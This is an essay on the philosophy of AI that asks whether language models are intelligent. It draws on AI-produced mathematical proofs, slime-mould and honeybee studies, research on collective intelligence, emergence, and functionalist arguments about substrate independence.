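They then sort the evidence into three tiers. In February 2026, they judged that the best language models had reached the lower two. The lowest, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.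 The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Since hardly any human reaches the top tier, reaching it cannot be a condition of general intelligence, and a machine that did so would provide more evidence than we ever require of each other.

The argument depends on how we judge each other. We decide that a colleague understands her job from what she does and says, without inspecting her brain, because intelligence best explains her behavior. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues say that fairness requires the same method for machines, so anyone who accepts the inference for people and rejects it for language models has to name a difference that matters.

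The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the evidence, including where a system came from. In an ordinary grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but someone who knew that a factory had been making convincing fakes would be foolish to rely on a glance. In the same way, we know that a person's answers come from a human brain, which we already associate with intelligence, and that a chatbot's do not. Maudlin's doubt is about the history of language models rather than their material. He would find the inference to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

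Other critics focus on the word "general". *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", and finds the question itself a bigger problem than their answer. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that they first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later count a disembodied alien as generally intelligent even though it could not do tasks that involve controlling a body. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AGI has arrived. It weakens the capacity view less, because that view requires only that something other than a living agent have some intelligence.

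### The mathematical results of late 2026

The tier that language models had not reached in February looked different by December. The invariant subspace problem is a good example because the proof is short and the earlier work it relies on is documented. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation sends at least one line into itself. Mathematicians use such lines, and larger subspaces with the same property ("invariant subspaces"), to break complicated transformations into simpler pieces. The problem asks whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which still has lengths and angles. Specifically, it asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, complex space of this kind has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

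Matemáticas y sus fronteras tells the history. Per Enflo and Charles Read found exceptions in the 1980s, but only in the wider class of Banach spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that Hilbert spaces have no exceptions, then withdrew it when a gap appeared. Claude's five-page paper, which Anthropic released on December 2, 2026, constructs an exception. It builds the operator as the limit of a sequence, using increasingly large finite blocks that each send every vector to zero when applied enough times. It then derives a contradiction from the assumption that the operator has an invariant subspace.

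OpenAI's October result had ruled out only *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which must also be invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. This was an easier target because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks separate using projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's construction links copies of the same block through small disturbances. We can therefore say fairly precisely what Claude's construction borrowed and what it added.

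Lean checked each step of the proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore unpacked every definition in the statement and found that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not merely Banach spaces. The audit also rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it.

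Some disproofs are less informative. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a formula from Claude that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed, since there are a great many polynomials and machines are better than people at going through them. For the December result, Claude needed an argument that no subspace of an infinite-dimensional space would work, because no search could try them all.

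Valiant's conjecture also required a proof of impossibility. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians know fast methods for calculating determinants of any size. Claude proved that there is no comparable method for permanents. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs his own AI company, says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose.

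A less famous case comes closer to a controlled comparison. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, had spent a year working with AI models on a 1965 conjecture about rearranging objects by swapping neighbours, and together they had produced a proof of about 150 pages. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) recounts that in September he asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to start from scratch without seeing that proof. Within hours it had two new central ideas, which led to a proof of fewer than 30 pages. He had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful.

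These results show that a system with no metabolism can settle questions that specialists could not settle for decades. If solving problems at this level is sufficient for intelligence, then a system can be intelligent without being alive. The results do not show that this ability could have arisen in a world without life. Language models learned from human writing, so the ability may still have needed living mathematicians to develop.

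It is harder to say whether the results reach the top tier, because "revolutionary" can describe either the problem solved or the ideas used. The Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies as a problem. Opinions on the ideas are more mixed in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had already toyed with, while the full proof seemed to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. Before the Riemann, Valiant and invariant subspace proofs, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had said in El Mostrador that AI was widening the range of what people could prove but not the range of ideas. Root.cz notes that many of the November results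 share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems.

Finding a proof is also only part of a mathematician's work, and people had posed all of these problems long before. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, which let hospitals make MRI images from far fewer scans, and doubts that current models would have known to ask the questions that led to it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about "why?" and that the Riemann proof did not answer that question. The proof may still contain an explanation that nobody has extracted. Understanding AI also points out that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

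The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. The comparison works if mathematics is essentially something people do for the sake of understanding. It is less useful for judging ability, because the helicopter does get to the top. Whether Claude can find proofs is a different question from whether to call its work "mathematics."

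### Are people and language models both black boxes?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only people are black boxes. We do not fully know how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no explanation for it as good as intelligence. Engineers built language models, and we know that the models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. To show that a machine is intelligent, one would need behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

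This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day worked out completely how brain cells produce a mathematician's proof, the same reasoning would imply that the mathematician was no longer intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people still count as intelligent because we derive the concept of intelligence from them. But then the difference depends on who set the standard, not on whether we know the mechanism.

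"It predicts text" describes how developers trained the network and what form its output takes, but it does not explain why the output was a valid construction of an operator with no invariant subspaces instead of one of the many possible plausible-looking failures. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. A full account of the mechanism might well describe the network reasoning its way to the answer, and it would then explain how the machine's intelligence works without replacing intelligence as the explanation.

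A stronger asymmetry comes from training. Language models learned to reproduce human writing, so we would expect them to sound like us whether or not they were intelligent. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says that engineers arrange machine text to look like human text and that readers supply the understanding themselves. An actor who has learned a surgeon's lines will sound like a surgeon, so how he sounds is weak evidence that he can operate. For the same reason, fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a chatbot than in a stranger. But if the actor performs a new operation and the patient recovers, his script doesn't explain the success. Similarly, Claude had no existing proof of Valiant's conjecture to imitate.

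### Can the tests used to build a system also certify it?

Salvaggio's other charge is circularity. He says that engineers designed language models to convince people who judge intelligence by behaviour, and that using the same tests to build a system and then evaluate it proves nothing. The worry is reasonable. A school that taught only last year's exam paper could not cite the marks on that paper as evidence of a good education.

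The simplest version of this objection, that a model only repeats solutions from its training data, fails when the model produces original results. The developers could not have trained Claude on the solution to the invariant subspace problem, since there was none. Claude did learn from earlier work, including OpenAI's. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University made the same point to El Mostrador about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's system followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for years. But human mathematicians also start from published work, and using it to solve a new problem is not cheating.

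A subtler version of the concern remains, which is that the test that certified Claude's proofs may be similar to the tests used to train it, since post-training in mathematics relies on automatic checks and Lean is one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses a related suspicion, that one computer is marking another's homework. It answers that the two programs are very different, because AI models are statistical, while the core of Lean mechanically applies a few logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of that core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

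The test is independent of Claude, but it is good mainly because a proof that passes the checker is itself a success at proving, not just a sign of one. Conversation is only a sign of intelligence, so training a system to converse well can produce the sign without the intelligence. A system can train with the same checker that tests it without making the test circular, just as a high jumper can practise with the bar used in competition. Salvaggio partly concedes this for programming. He writes that code either runs or it doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

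Salvaggio would still not call Claude intelligent. He describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, an impulse to raise doubts and settle them. A checked proof does not show whether anything like that went on inside Claude, so the results leave open whether it is intelligent by his definition. In mathematics, though, they do rule out the suspicion that the ability is only an appearance that the tests were bound to reward. Salvaggio's other examples have no such check. If developers train a model to console lonely people and grade it on whether users say they feel consoled, it may have learned to comfort them, or only to get good ratings.

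## Intelligence arising from parts that lack it

Wholes often have properties that their parts lack, which philosophers call emergent properties. Mathematicians can prove theorems although no single brain cell can, so the fact that no single transistor can prove a theorem does not show that a machine made of transistors cannot really prove one. The word "emergent" covers both a modest claim and a radical one, and the capacity view depends only on the modest one.

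### Weak and strong emergence

In the simplest kind of emergence, which Bedau calls nominal in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a whole has a kind of property that its parts could not have. For example, a circle has a shape although the points on it do not, and a short piece of geometry is enough to derive the shape from the points. In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole also follows from the parts, but their interactions are so complex that there is no simple explanation, and one may have to simulate them step by step. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that no account of the parts, however long, could explain.

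A standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, played on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. The rules contain nothing about movement, yet a pattern of five squares called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Few people would guess this from the rules, but working through the four steps by hand confirms it.

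Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines emergence a little differently, calling a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He groups the cognitive behaviour of artificial neural networks with the Game of Life, as things that can be deduced with enough effort.

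If intelligence means what a system can work out or achieve, weak emergence is enough, because what the parts do together determines what the whole does. Block's added condition, that the system must produce its answers in the right way, doesn't change this, since a full description of the parts would also show how the system processes information. Strong emergence might support the agent view, because an extra law of nature could apply only to living things. But Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science. Someone who thinks intelligence includes conscious experience may still need strong emergence, but they would have to defend that definition first.

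### How a slime mould finds the shortest path

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives on bacteria and yeasts. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on its behaviour, describes it as a single cell that has millions of nuclei and can grow to 900 square centimetres. It has no neurons. The cell forms a network of tubes behind its advancing edge, and fluid flows back and forth through them every few minutes.

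Each small patch of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically. When a patch touches food, its rhythm speeds up and it softens, so fluid flows towards it. Neighbouring patches synchronise their rhythms, which sends waves of contraction through the cell. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and tubes that carry little gradually shrink. A wider tube then carries still more fluid, so small differences between tubes grow.

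Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, express this feedback in two equations:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{D_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j)}{L_{ij}},\qquad \frac{dD_{ij}}{dt}=f(|Q_{ij}|)-D_{ij}$$

$Q_{ij}$ is the flow through the tube between junctions $i$ and $j$, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the pressures at its ends, and $L_{ij}$ is its length. $D_{ij}$ measures how easily fluid passes through the tube. It depends on the fourth power of the radius, so doubling the radius lets through sixteen times as much fluid at the same pressure. In the second equation, $f$ is the growth caused by flow, which levels off at high flow, and $-D_{ij}$ makes an unused tube shrink.

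The simplest case has just two tubes between two food sources, and Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki (2017) analyse it in detail in *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*. Suppose one tube is twice as long as the other and both start with a $D$ of 0.5. The short tube gets two thirds of the flow. With Meyer and colleagues' usual growth function, and shrinkage as in the equation above, its $D$ rises at a rate of 0.33 while that of the long tube falls at 0.07. This sends even more of the flow through the short tube, and the long one eventually disappears, although no part of the cell has measured or compared the two lengths.

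Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, had shown the real organism doing something similar. They covered a sheet of agar jelly with plastic film, leaving only the corridors of a maze exposed, and placed pieces of slime mould throughout them. The pieces merged into one cell that filled the maze. When the researchers put food at the entrance and exit, the cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single thick tube marked the shortest path. The maze had only four possible routes, so the problem was not very hard, but the researchers concluded that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence".

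In a harder experiment, Tero and colleagues put food at 36 points representing cities around Tokyo, on a map about 17 centimetres wide, and placed a small slime mould on Tokyo. Over about 26 hours, it spread across most of the land and then thinned out into a network connecting the food. In some trials, they used bright light, which the organism avoids, to represent mountains and lakes.

Tero and colleagues compared the slime mould's networks with the real railway, measuring both against the shortest network that could connect all the cities. The railway was about 1.8 times as long as this minimum, and the slime mould's networks averaged 1.75 times over 21 trials. For both, the average distance between cities along the network was 85% of that in the minimal network. The railway was more robust, since only 4% of single breaks would cut off part of it, compared with 14% for the slime mould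 with lighting and 20% without. The slime mould reached a similar compromise between total length, travel distance and robustness, though its networks varied from trial to trial and did not copy the railway.

A simulation using the equations also produced networks like these. With some settings, its networks had a ratio of robustness to length of 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for both the railway and the slime mould, and the same average distances. This is good evidence that the slime mould's ability is only weakly emergent. If local rules about flow and width are enough to generate such a network, we need not suppose that the living cell adds some further power.

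### Is that intelligence?

Milk can also solve a maze. *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (Adamatzky, 2017) describes a demonstration by Masakazu Matsumoto with Lego bricks, two litres of water and half a litre of milk. Liquid flows most easily along the shortest route, and nothing drives it into dead ends, where there is no drop in pressure, so the milk traces the solution. Electric current can solve a maze in the same way. An earlier survey, *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (Adamatzky, 2016), covers twelve laboratory maze solvers, some living and some not. It suggests that they all work in two stages: a gradient forms that reflects the distance from every point to the exit, and then something follows the gradient.

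The comparison with milk seems fair for the maze experiment. Slime mould is more impressive, and unlike milk, when it has to weigh one thing against another or when circumstances change. According to Reid, it prefers poor food in the dark to better food under bright light, but will risk the light if the food there is at least five times as concentrated. In another experiment, researchers exposed it to cold, dry air at regular intervals. It slowed down each time, and after three exposures it slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air had not changed.

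The organism's abilities also have limits. In a maze with more than 32,000 possible paths, it often built a longer network than necessary, though it found the shortest one after the experimenters changed the maze and it had to start again. It avoids its own slime trail, which works as a kind of memory outside the body. Avoiding the trail helps the organism escape a U-shaped trap, but in a complicated maze it can prevent the organism from turning back after a mistake. Researchers have not yet convincingly shown that it can learn to associate one stimulus with another, as Pavlov's dogs did.

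Some biologists would rather not call any of this cognition. Reid cites two who prefer "information processing", but worries that people can use strict definitions to exclude results they dislike. Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, apply "cognition" very broadly but use "intelligence" more carefully, associating it with compressing past experience. By that standard, the cold-air experiment is better evidence of intelligence than the maze, because the cell seems to have retained the interval between exposures. Adamatzky's objection and the search-efficiency measure $K$ lead to a similar conclusion, that finding a short path faster than chance does not require much intelligence, whereas coping with changes to the problem may require more.

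### How a swarm chooses a home

Each bee in a honeybee swarm has a brain, but no single bee can do what the swarm does. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Visscher and Passino in American Scientist, describes how the biologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of a swarm without any nectar or pollen. He suspected that they were scouts reporting on possible homes. By the article's account, a swarm has up to 10,000 bees, of which several hundred search for nest sites and find a dozen or more. Most bees never see any of the sites, and most scouts see only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* of human teams. This means that hardly any bee can compare the sites.

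A scout that finds a hollow tree returns and performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where the tree is. She dances more intensely for a better site. Other scouts follow her directions and may then dance for the same site. Every scout stops dancing after a while, however good the site, so a poor site that attracts few new dancers gradually drops out, according to *The neglected bee trees*. Scouts also give "stop signals" to bees dancing for rival sites. When enough bees are committed to one site, the swarm takes off for it.

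*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives an equation for the process, which amounts to:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\gamma_i x_u+x_i\Big(\rho_i x_u-\sum_{j}\beta_{ji}\,x_j-\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of bees committed to site $i$, and $x_u$ is the share still uncommitted. The first term represents bees that discover the site for themselves. The brackets contain the rate at which the site's existing support grows. Recruitment by dancing raises this rate, and raises it more when more bees are uncommitted. Stop signals from bees that favour other sites lower it, as does supporters' loss of interest.

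Stop signals matter most when two sites are equally good. Suppose 30% of the bees favour site A, 20% favour site B and half are undecided, and set $\rho$ and $\beta$ to 1 for both sites. With recruitment alone, both camps grow at a rate of 50%, so A's supporters still outnumber B's three to two and neither site wins. Stop signals remove the same number of bees from each camp (0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of the swarm per unit of time), but this is a bigger share of the smaller camp. A's growth rate falls to 30% and B's to 20%, so the ratio shifts further in A's favour. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* also credits stop signals with preventing deadlock between similar options.

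Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose by offering each one five nest boxes, one of high quality and four merely acceptable. The swarm chose the best box in four of five trials. Random choice would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time. The experiment was small, but together with the equation it strongly supports the claim that a group can choose well among options that almost none of its members has compared.

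*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that some researchers see close parallels between how animals interact in a group and how neurons interact in a brain. If they are right, a human decision may also emerge from many small contests among neurons, none of which has information about all the options.

### Human groups

The members of a human group are already intelligent, so the question is whether the group has an ability of its own. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included solving puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. Psychologists find a similar pattern in individuals and call it general intelligence,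 so Woolley's team called theirs collective intelligence, or *c*.

*c* correlated only weakly with the members' average score on an intelligence test (about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

Two papers from 2017 disputed this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the available data and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained around 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no detectable difference.

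In a 2021 meta-analysis, Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust *c* factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. The evidence now favours a general factor, though Woolley co-wrote the paper, and the result would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated it. Even so, *c* is a correlation between test scores. It suggests that organisation contributes something beyond the members' talent, but it does not show that the group has a mind.

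### Many abilities or a few good ideas

AI researchers often use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In one set of results, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this is a poor use of the word. Some of the jumps become smooth improvements when researchers give partial credit for nearly correct answers, and researchers can learn little from a jump in scores about what has changed inside the model.

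For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a new and simpler description that still predicts what the system does. For instance, engineers can predict how water will flow from its pressure and volume without tracking each molecule. A language model would have an emergent *capability* if it formed such compact descriptions internally and used them to do a task. Their best candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. But another study found that the representation might be a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves was weak.

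Krakauer and colleagues require more for emergent *intelligence* than for emergent capabilities. An intelligent system must use compact descriptions across many kinds of problem and adapt them with little effort. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists apply to gravity, electric charge and sound. Under this law, a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. By this standard, a calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it has many efficient procedures but cannot turn one into another. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and conclude that language models have at best shown emergent capabilities.

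Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this test. In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people who read the story found the solution without a hint that it was relevant. In another version, everyone who was given the hint found it.

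Experts are not much better at transferring what they know. Experienced surgeons have no particular advantage on a surgical simulator unless they have used that simulator before. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players find it harder than weaker players to adjust to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", a machine with millions of separate specialised skills and no unifying principles.

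The chess result fits compression better than Kilov suggests. Real positions are full of familiar formations, so a master can remember several pieces as one unit. Random positions have few such patterns, and no method of compression works well on noise. Masters therefore seem to have compact descriptions, but only of chess. Kilov's evidence shows only that human compression is usually limited to a particular field, and he accepts that the inverse square law and similar discoveries are exceptions. People can also become experts in a new field fairly quickly, which a fixed collection of skills could not do. A system that develops new skills when it needs them would be much closer to human intelligence than one whose builders had to add each skill.

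Research since 2025 on how language models work internally gives each side some support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025, Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Krakauer and colleagues quote the paper's remark about the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. But Anthropic also found that the model reused some internal features, which is a small-scale example of using one idea in different settings. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for "small" and "opposite", then separate ones to produce the word in each language. Some features it used for addition were also active when it worked out which year a numbered volume of a journal came out.

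A system can predict accurately without compressing its data into the simplest explanation. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same general type on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they then trained it to predict the forces on the planets, it did not recover the inverse square law. The law that best described its answers changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network was small and trained on orbits alone, so the result may not apply to models trained on physics textbooks.

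The mathematical results of late 2026 suggest that the best models can now sometimes do more with less. Claude needed only five pages for the invariant subspace problem, and Claude Opus 5.5's proof for Verhoeff was about a fifth as long as the earlier one. Krakauer and colleagues could fairly ask to see the compact descriptions inside the model before calling this emergent intelligence. But Chen and colleagues' demand for equal treatment applies here too, so a short proof that rests on a new idea should count as much from a machine as from a mathematician.

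### No central part, but still a body

Slime moulds and swarms show that a system can make an intelligent choice without containing an intelligent part that makes it. No part of the slime mould has a map of Tokyo, and the swarm doesn't need any one scout to visit every site. So the fact that none of a language model's weights understands anything is no objection to calling the model intelligent.

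A defender of the agent view can accept all of this, because the slime mould and the swarm both maintain themselves. The slime mould's network is its body, and the fluid that selects the best route also carries its food. The swarm is choosing a place to live. Bruiger could therefore say that simple parts produce intelligence only when they together form an organism.

The simulation by Tero and colleagues is a partial reply, since it has no metabolism and designed networks at least as good as the slime mould's. But the researchers based its rules on a living organism and supplied the locations of the cities. A committee is no clearer a case, because its members have metabolisms even though it has none of its own. Of the systems considered here that people might call intelligent in more than a minimal sense, only language models have no living parts, and the two sides disagree about whether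 they are intelligent.

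## Whether the material matters

Language models run on silicon chips, whereas everything that both sides agree to call intelligent is made of living tissue. Anyone who thinks this difference alone rules out intelligent machines has to reject substrate independence, the claim that a property depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The usual argument for the substrate independence of intelligence has two premises and a conclusion:

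1. Intelligence consists in having a certain functional organisation, which is a pattern in which parts change one another's states, respond to inputs and produce outputs.
2. Different materials can have the same functional organisation.
3. So intelligence does not depend on the material.

A turnstile has a simple functional organisation. It is either locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. A steel bar, a computer program and a doorman can all follow this pattern, though the program can't physically block anyone.

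In the 1950s, the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that mental states are identical to brain states. Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s that creatures with very different brains could share a mental state such as pain. He suggested that a state is pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to. Philosophers call this view functionalism, and they call it multiple realisation when physically different systems have the same property. Jerry Fodor applied the idea to science in general. Economists have laws about money that hold whether people pay with coins or cheques, so a study of metal and paper could not replace economics. Fodor thought brain science could not replace psychology for much the same reason. Pain is a conscious experience, so a critic can reasonably doubt that its role is all there is to it. Functionalism is more plausible for intelligence,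 which concerns what a system can work out or achieve.

Functionalism would be trivial if any object had whatever organisation we read into it. The philosopher John Searle claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replies that a system runs a program only if its physical states reliably cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, including in situations that never come up. Three on-off switches have eight possible combinations, and each must lead to the correct next combination. If the next combinations were random, the chance of getting all eight right would be one in 8<sup>8</sup>, or about one in 17 million. Chalmers also considers a system of 1,000 parts with ten settings each, which has 10<sup>1000</sup> combinations, so a wall has practically no chance of matching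 it.

### Several materials or any material

Full substrate independence means that any material will do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth thinks this is unlikely for any mental state. He uses "substrate flexibility" for the weaker claim that some materials other than living tissue would work. The capacity view requires only the weaker claim, though for present-day AI it also requires that silicon be one of those materials.

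How much the material matters also depends on the job. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's distinction between things that are medium independent and things that are merely multiply realisable. A corkscrew is merely multiply realisable, because people can make one out of many materials, but all of them must be rigid to act on a cork. A code for numbers is medium independent, because it can use anything with enough distinguishable states. If intelligence is like the code, almost any material could in principle support it. If it is more like the corkscrew, fewer materials would be suitable, but there may still be several.

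Functionalism alone does not determine how long the list is. Chalmers holds that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, but Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise treats whether living tissue has features that no other material can copy as an empirical question. The second premise is therefore a claim about physics and engineering, which a definition of intelligence cannot establish.

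### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The best-known argument for silicon minds is a thought experiment that Chalmers (1995) develops in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital signals, and convert its output back. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, they can remove the converters between the two chips, which can communicate directly. They continue until chips have replaced every neuron and any other cells that turn out to matter. Your behaviour never changes, because each chip responds exactly as its neuron would have.

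Chalmers uses this story to argue about consciousness. Suppose that the finished silicon brain feels nothing. Either your experience vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, which would require a very odd law of nature, or it faded gradually. If it faded, halfway through you might be at a basketball game, seeing the bright red uniforms as dull pink while sincerely insisting that you saw bright red. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the experience would probably survive. As Seth reports, Block objects that this begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice.

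The argument about intelligence doesn't need the fading colours. After the operation you can do everything you could do before, so you are equally intelligent by any definition based on performance. You also meet Block's condition that a system must produce its answers in the right way, because the chips interact in the same pattern as the neurons did. Anyone who said you had stopped being intelligent, even though you still solved the same problems by the same steps, would need a reason to think that living tissue matters apart from anything it does.

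The harder question is whether such chips are possible. Seth describes an argument by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that non-living parts would inevitably behave differently, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and very precise timing all influence neurons. Rosa Cao, another philosopher, gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain but passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. The philosopher Paul Thagard compares the operation with heart replacement. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, and decades later they still used such devices only temporarily because of problems with rejection, durability and power.

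An artificial heart does pump blood while it lasts, though, so its history shows that replacing an organ is difficult, not that only muscle can pump. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's objections also weaken the argument about consciousness more than the one about intelligence. Chalmers needs behaviour to stay exactly the same because his argument depends on what the patient sincerely says. A person whose chips made them a little slower or changed their choice of words could still be highly intelligent.

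### Coarse and fine descriptions

A brain has many functional organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. Chalmers notes that one could even treat it as two parts, the left and right hemispheres. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts two more useful levels. Input-output functionalists think that if two systems' outputs depend on their inputs in the same way, the systems have the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. Mainstream functionalists think that the processing in between also matters, down to the level of neurons.

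Pelczar illustrates the difference with a version of Block's lookup table that controls a human body by using spreadsheets to match sensory signals with muscle commands. With enough spreadsheets, the body would behave just as it did when it had a brain. Mainstream functionalists deny that this system has a mind, but Pelczar accepts that it would have the same beliefs and other cognitive properties that the person had.

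Whether silicon could support intelligence can depend on which level of organisation matters. If only inputs and outputs matter, silicon needs only to produce the right responses. If the pattern of signals between neurons matters, silicon might still reproduce it. If every chemical that affects every cell matters, perhaps only living cells could have the right organisation.

This creates a difficulty for the argument, because "functional organisation" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means a very detailed description, the first premise is safe, since anything that worked like a brain down to the last molecule would surely be as intelligent as one, but the second premise is doubtful. A much less detailed description makes the second premise easy to accept, but the spreadsheets then become a counterexample to the first. The argument works best with a description that has enough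 detail to exclude the spreadsheets but leaves out most of the chemistry. Such a description probably exists. Two people who are equally good at algebra differ in countless molecular details, so the most detailed description includes much more than algebra requires.

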